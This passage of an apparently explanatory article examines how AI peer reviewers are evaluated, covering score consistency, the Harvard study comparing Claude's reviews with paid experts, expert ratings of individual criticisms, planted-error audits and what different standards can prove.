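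The news report also describes a test in which nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference was inevitable, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. The human score in the Stanford test had the same advantage.

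Wei and colleagues measure errors against human ratings, so if all eight models gave lower scores because of a real flaw that reviewers usually miss, those scores would count as correlated errors. The models do notice different things from human reviewers, since all eight together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the humans raised. Carnegie Mellon University also reports that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap with one another far more than human reviewers' do. A panel worth three people for scoring may therefore be worth more or less than three as a source of criticism. King and Worthington (2026) compare the written reviews instead of the scores in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*.

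### Whether an AI repeats its own scores

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study in which Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

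Requiring all ten scores to be identical is a strict test. If each paper that failed it received only two different scores, two random runs of GPT-6-Sol would match 76% of the time if the ten scores usually split five to five, and 91% of the time if they usually split nine to one. Across the models, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

Voss considers it a basic failure for a reviewer to change a paper's score from 6 to 7 within a week. Few human reviewers would meet that standard. Reviewers' first-round ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and people who compare the same chatbot answers twice often change their minds.

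A better way to judge the random variation is to compare it with how much a model's scores differ between papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review each of ten ICLR papers ten times. The standard deviation of repeated scores was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two others, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model's average scores for different papers have a standard deviation of 1 point, random variation of 0.5 points gives a correlation between two runs of

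1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

If the model rates almost every paper 6 or 7 and its averages vary by only 0.5 points, the same random variation lowers the correlation to 0.5. This is because a one-point change covers most of the range the model uses.

Developers can remove this variation by running the model several times and averaging the scores. If the correlation between runs is 0.8, averaging many runs would raise a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer to 0.42/√0.8 = 0.47. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, it would raise it to 0.59. Averaging would not remove any consistent bias, so a model can give nearly the same scores on every run and still be a poor judge of papers.

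Random variation in scores can also hide serious problems in a paper. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in a paper and had three Claude models review it. The errors lowered the scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When either of the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, reviewed the original paper twice, its scores differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points. Yet the models' reviews often quoted the wrong numbers. More runs would make the small drop easier to detect, but errors that the review points out would still have little effect on the score.

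Scores can also shift when a company updates its model, and repeated runs of one version cannot reveal this. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* therefore advises against treating these scores as stable measurements of a paper's quality. It recommends that anyone deploying an AI reviewer track the model's version and check that the acceptance threshold still works. For a reviewer as lenient as the one in The AI Scientist, even a small shift in scores could change the decision on many papers near the threshold.

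## Claims that AI evaluates better than experts, and what could establish them

A test that counts human verdicts as correct also counts raters' shared mistakes as correct. It can therefore show that an AI is less noisy than one person, but not that it judges better than people do.

Such a test can even penalise better judgment. Let v be the correlation between a paper's true merit and its shared quality, so that v is 1 if reviewers collectively get merit right. If rater noise is unrelated to merit, then

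judge of shared quality with one reviewer: √r1

judge of true merit with one reviewer: v × √r1

Suppose the correlation between two reviewers' scores (r1) is 0.3, and the correlation between the quality reviewers agree on and true merit (v) is 0.7. A judge that predicts this shared quality perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at 0.55, while a judge that predicts true merit perfectly would correlate at 0.38. Under the normal model, the first agrees with a reviewer on 68% of random pairs and the second on 63%, so the better judge scores lower on this test. If v were below 0.55, the judge of true merit would agree with reviewers less than they agree with one another. Nobody knows v for scientific papers, because estimating it requires a measure of merit that doesn't come from reviewers.

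### Claude against paid reviewers

King and Worthington claim that AI reviews are now better than those of human experts at their best. Their 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics to comment on drafts before journal submission. Ten manuscripts had two reviewers, for a total of 134 human reviews. Reviewers had to read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, points out that these conditions favour the human reviewers, since most journal referees are unpaid and overburdened.

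Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had no tools and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In the tuned condition, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the tuned review with the human one. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

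| Test | Human reviews | Claude's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, with GPT-5.5 as judge | 0 of 134 | 132 of 134 |
| Choices by former journal editors | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicts (matched condition) | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one such claim (matched condition) | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The three editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. It concludes that the editors' views were closer to the AI judge's than to their colleagues'.

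But GPT-5.5 picked Claude's review in nearly every pair, so its agreement with the editors is just how often they also picked Claude's (26 of 30 choices, or 87%). A program that always picked the AI review without reading anything would match them equally well. Two editors who each picked the AI review 87% of the time at random would agree 77% of the time, so the observed 80% agreement is barely above chance. The editors clearly preferred Claude's reviews overall, but their votes are little evidence of which human reviews came closest.

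The same percentages show roughly how the editors voted. One editor never chose a human review. If all three judged the same ten pairs, 80% agreement means that they split on three, and the four votes for human reviews must have been two on one pair and one on each of the other two. For nine of the ten manuscripts, therefore, most of the editors preferred Claude's review. With so few manuscripts, the 95% interval for that share runs from 56% to nearly 100%.

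Checking the reviews' claims provides stronger evidence, because it compares them with the manuscripts instead of relying on anyone's preference. A model split the reviews into separate claims about the manuscript and marked a claim wrong only if the text contradicted it, for instance if a reviewer said robustness checks were missing when they were in section 5. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports 152 errors in 956 assessments of human claims and 57 in 1,039 assessments of Claude's.

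Errors that the checker overlooked are unlikely to account for a gap of ten percentage points. The checker would miss some of Claude's errors if it misread manuscripts in the same way as Claude, but when people rechecked 90 of its verdicts, they disagreed with only three, and in all three the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. It also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had made by changing a few words in true ones.

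A low error rate still doesn't make a review useful. A reviewer can avoid contradiction by making only safe observations, and the check doesn't count serious problems that a reviewer failed to mention.

### Objections to the Harvard study

AI judges may rate AI reviews highly because models tend to make similar judgments. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises this objection and cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which appeared five months before the Harvard study. In that paper's tests on ICLR submissions, AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 and with human scores at only 0.15.

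These two correlations show how much the models share that people do not. With an r1 of 0.20 for ICLR 2026, an AI score that correlates with a human score at 0.15 has a squared correlation with shared quality of

0.15² / 0.20 = 0.11

If two AI reviewers agreed only on the quality that human reviewers also respond to, their scores would therefore correlate at about 0.11. The remaining 0.38 of the correlation comes from something that AI reviewers respond to and human reviewers don't. It could be a common bias, or it could be real merit that human reviewers miss. Either way, GPT-5.5's verdict on a review by Claude is not an independent opinion, even though different companies built the two models.

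King and Worthington anticipated part of this problem. They had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments, and GPT-5.5 still never preferred a human review. The human reviews' average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. Length doesn't explain the result either, since Claude's reviews won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews won more than 90% of comparisons whichever model judged, so preference leakage, in which a judge favors related models, is not the main cause.

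These controls cannot remove the effect of any preference for certain content that GPT-5.5 and Claude share. GPT-5.5 also scored the reviews in seven areas, and the human reviews scored lowest on figures and tables, at 2.95 against 7.57 for Claude's. Many human reviews never mentioned the figures. The reviewers may have overlooked them, or they may have seen nothing wrong with them and used the space for something more important. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026), which collects other critics' findings, reports that a language model drew up the seven areas and that nobody had compared them with areas people would choose.

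Erz also finds a success rate near 100% suspicious in itself. Such rates are normal when a test compares two very different groups, as when GPT-4 and human voters judged unequal chatbots in MT-Bench. But a judge that gives the same verdict on almost every pair might be reacting to any feature that separates the groups. The controls rule out style and length, the two most obvious candidates, but not thoroughness. The judge could prefer a long list of sound but minor points to one decisive objection every time.

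The editors could in principle have corrected for this, but they had not read the manuscripts, and it is hard to tell whether a criticism is important, or even relevant, without knowing the paper. Li argues that they therefore couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth, and Erz adds that they may have been working outside their own fields. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports a further check in which the judge had the full manuscript and preferred Claude's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. But that judge was again an AI, so no human judge in the study had both read the paper and compared its reviews.

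The objections weaken the claim but do not refute it. The study provides good evidence that Claude makes fewer false statements about a manuscript than paid experts do, and some evidence that editors prefer its reviews. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the manuscripts, nor did they study decisions about what to publish.

### Asking the authors

Authors know their own papers, so they can tell whether a criticism is correct. The largest survey of authors' views on AI reviews followed AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely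 to overemphasise minor issues and make technical errors.

Li lists the three main weaknesses that the AAAI-26 survey found in AI reviews: poor judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. He also points out that authors did not have to answer the AI's criticisms one by one, as they normally must with a referee's. Trivial objections are less of a burden when authors can ignore them, so the same reviews might have annoyed authors more in an ordinary review process.

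Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not consider AI reviews better than human ones. He cites another survey in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The AAAI-26 result does not fit his conclusion well, but the reviews were labeled, so respondents' general opinions of AI could have affected their answers in either direction. Authors also have an interest in the outcome and may prefer whichever review requires less work.

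Comparisons at journals have also had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. The two studies used different models, human reviewers and criteria, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

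### Rating one criticism at a time

Whole reviews are hard to compare because each mixes good points with bad ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits reviews into single criticisms. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original human reviews the publisher had released. Three AI reviewers read the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

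The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. A criticism that passed all three tests counted as fully positive. GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully positive 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper (p = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the top-rated human.

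The separate ratings come from CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, the project's own web page.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |

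GPT-5.2 was wrong about twice as often as the top-rated human (13.8% of criticisms against 7.7%), whereas the Harvard study found the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 leads because the scientists considered its correct criticisms more important and better supported. The Harvard study used a newer model and counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, while these scientists could also reject a criticism that reflected a misunderstanding of how their field works.

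Choosing the top-rated human for each paper probably makes the comparison harder for the AI, because some reviewers rank first through lucky ratings. Random mistakes by the scientists would also tend to shrink GPT-5.2's lead, but a taste they shared could create one. The AI's criticisms came as a claim followed by quotations and comments, while human criticisms were often a few plain sentences. The scientists could probably recognise the AI's format, and it was well suited to a question about evidence.

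A more serious problem is that the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviews had 8.8 on average and one had 72. A reviewer who may list only five points will leave out the weaker ones, which raises the share that are good. The comparison includes 1,139 criticisms by top-rated humans and 442 by GPT-5.2, so the number that passed all three tests was roughly

top-rated humans: 0.482 × 1,139 = 549

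GPT-5.2: 0.600 × 442 = 265

GPT-5.2 had the higher success rate, but the human reviewers made about twice as many good criticisms. In a comparison of full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, and the other two models did so on less than a third.

The number of criticisms affects comparisons between AI reviewers in the same way. The researchers built their own reviewing tool and tested it against two others on a benchmark derived from the study. On this benchmark, 95.5% of their tool's criticisms counted as good, compared with 59.8% for the Stanford reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. But their tool made only 4.7 criticisms per paper, while Stanford's made 11.1 and OpenAIReview made 18.6. Their tool therefore made about 4.5 good criticisms per paper, compared with 6.6 for Stanford's and 10.7 for OpenAIReview. An author with time to sort through a long list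 might prefer OpenAIReview, even though it had the lowest success rate.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the human reviewers did not. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious. Three AI reviewers together covered most of the aspects of a paper that the human reviewers criticised, but made only about half of the human reviewers' specific criticisms.

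The AI reviewers also found problems that people had missed, and about 26% of their criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews. A test of agreement would count these as errors, but here a scientist could check whether each one was right. Expert checking is therefore a better way to test claims that AI surpasses reviewers, although the experts' ratings of significance are still opinions.

### Planting errors

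Researchers can test a reviewer without relying on opinions by putting an error into a paper and checking whether the reviewer finds it. Disagreement between people then does not limit the score, just as it does not on benchmarks with checkable answers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as contradictions between sections. They ranged from subtle, such as a slightly different second decimal in the abstract, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The researchers also gave each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find all the planted errors.

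The best system found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, and another found 81.1% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. So one AI reviewer's result is a poor guide to what AI reviewers in general can do.

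The audit also shows that an AI reviewer can agree with human reviewers and still miss many errors. The Stanford reviewer's scores matched one human reviewer's about as well as a second human's did, but it found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found almost none in either field. Training on reviews evidently did not teach it to check a paper, though a model that small may be unable to learn this from any data.

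Zubeldia and colleagues tested no human reviewers, so their audit cannot show that AI finds more errors than people. Li describes another study that planted errors in clinical trials and compared how many AI and people found, and accepts that AI is good at spotting errors. Гоменюк (2026) reports that language models were better than people at finding methodological errors, with Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. That article, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, is a Russian news report, probably about the same study.

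Li objects that this has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. Planted errors are indeed limited to those that can be inserted by editing the text, which excludes an experiment that was badly conceived from the start. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, language models inserted the errors, and other models may notice such errors more easily than the mistakes scientists make. A model can also find an error without giving it much weight. In *PaperAnchor*, the three Claude models quoted the erroneous numbers but hardly lowered their scores.

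### When an outcome settles the matter

Some judgments are eventually proved right or wrong. In medicine, researchers can test an AI on solved cases, in which a biopsy or the later course of the illness established the diagnosis. An AI that names the confirmed disease more often than doctors do is better at that task, even if every doctor disagreed with it on some cases. Such tests leave out patients whose illness nobody identified, and they don't measure other parts of a doctor's work, such as helping a patient choose between treatments.

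Forecasts work the same way, but the outcomes are themselves noisy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster who predicts that it will happen is wrong three times in ten. The formula for the accuracy ceiling therefore also applies here, with p as the chance of the event instead of the share of raters who prefer an answer. But the noise comes from the world rather than from a group of people with common tastes, so a forecaster who beats all the experts over enough questions does predict better.

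Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take thousands of questions when their forecasts are close. Suppose that every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and that the penalty for each forecast is the square of its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 70% then has an average penalty of 0.21 per question, and one who always says 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. It takes about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the weaker forecaster always says 65% instead, it takes about 2,600.

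Research papers have outcomes too, such as successful replications, retractions and citations, but a reviewer's verdict can influence them. A funder also never learns what most of the proposals it rejected would have achieved, so it can check an AI's advice only on projects that people approved. If an AI's main advantage were recognising good proposals that panels reject, this check would not show it.

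### What each standard can prove

The table compares five standards by the claims they could support.

| Standard | What a win over experts would show | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The AI finds more errors of the planted kinds | Faults in the basic idea, importance, originality |
| Later outcomes | The AI predicts better, even where experts agree | Work that nobody carried out, qualities with no visible result |
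| Checkable answers | The AI recognises correct answers more often | Clarity, tact, whether the question was worth asking |
| A larger panel | The AI predicts the pool's shared opinion better than one expert does | Mistakes and tastes that the whole pool shares |
| Experts who see both arguments | The AI's reasons more often survive scrutiny | Problems that both sides missed, differences of taste |

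A larger panel is the easiest of these to arrange for open-ended work. With an r1 of 0.3, the average of 20 reviewers has a reliability of 0.90. A single reviewer outside the panel would correlate with that average at 0.52, and a perfect judge of shared quality would correlate at 0.95. This gap leaves plenty of room to show that an AI is more accurate than one expert, if accuracy means predicting what experts in general think.

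Showing experts both arguments can reveal a mistake that most of a panel would have made. If nine reviewers overlook an error in a proof and an AI points it out, the AI looks wrong when compared with the panel's average, but an expert who reads its objection can check the proof. The NeurIPS chairs did something similar in 2021 when they rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other committee had found a fatal flaw in each.

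An expert who judges disagreements between an AI and a human expert may favor the better-written argument over the correct one. Suppose the two disagree on many points and each is right half the time. A second expert reads both arguments and sides with the AI in 90% of the cases where it is right, but also in 40% of those where it is wrong, because it argues well. The AI then wins 65% of the disputes (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), even though it is right no more often than the human.

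Researchers could reduce this effect by having one model write up both arguments at the same length and in the same style, much as King and Worthington did with the human reviews. They could also mix in disputes with known answers, such as whether a planted error is really an error, and measure how often the AI's arguments mislead the experts. The formula for correcting a judge's score then recovers the true share of disputes in which the AI was right:

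(0.65 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50

The correction works only if experts are misled as often in disputes with known answers as in the rest. That is plausible for disputes about proofs or statistics. Few disputes about whether an idea is original or important have known answers to test the experts on.
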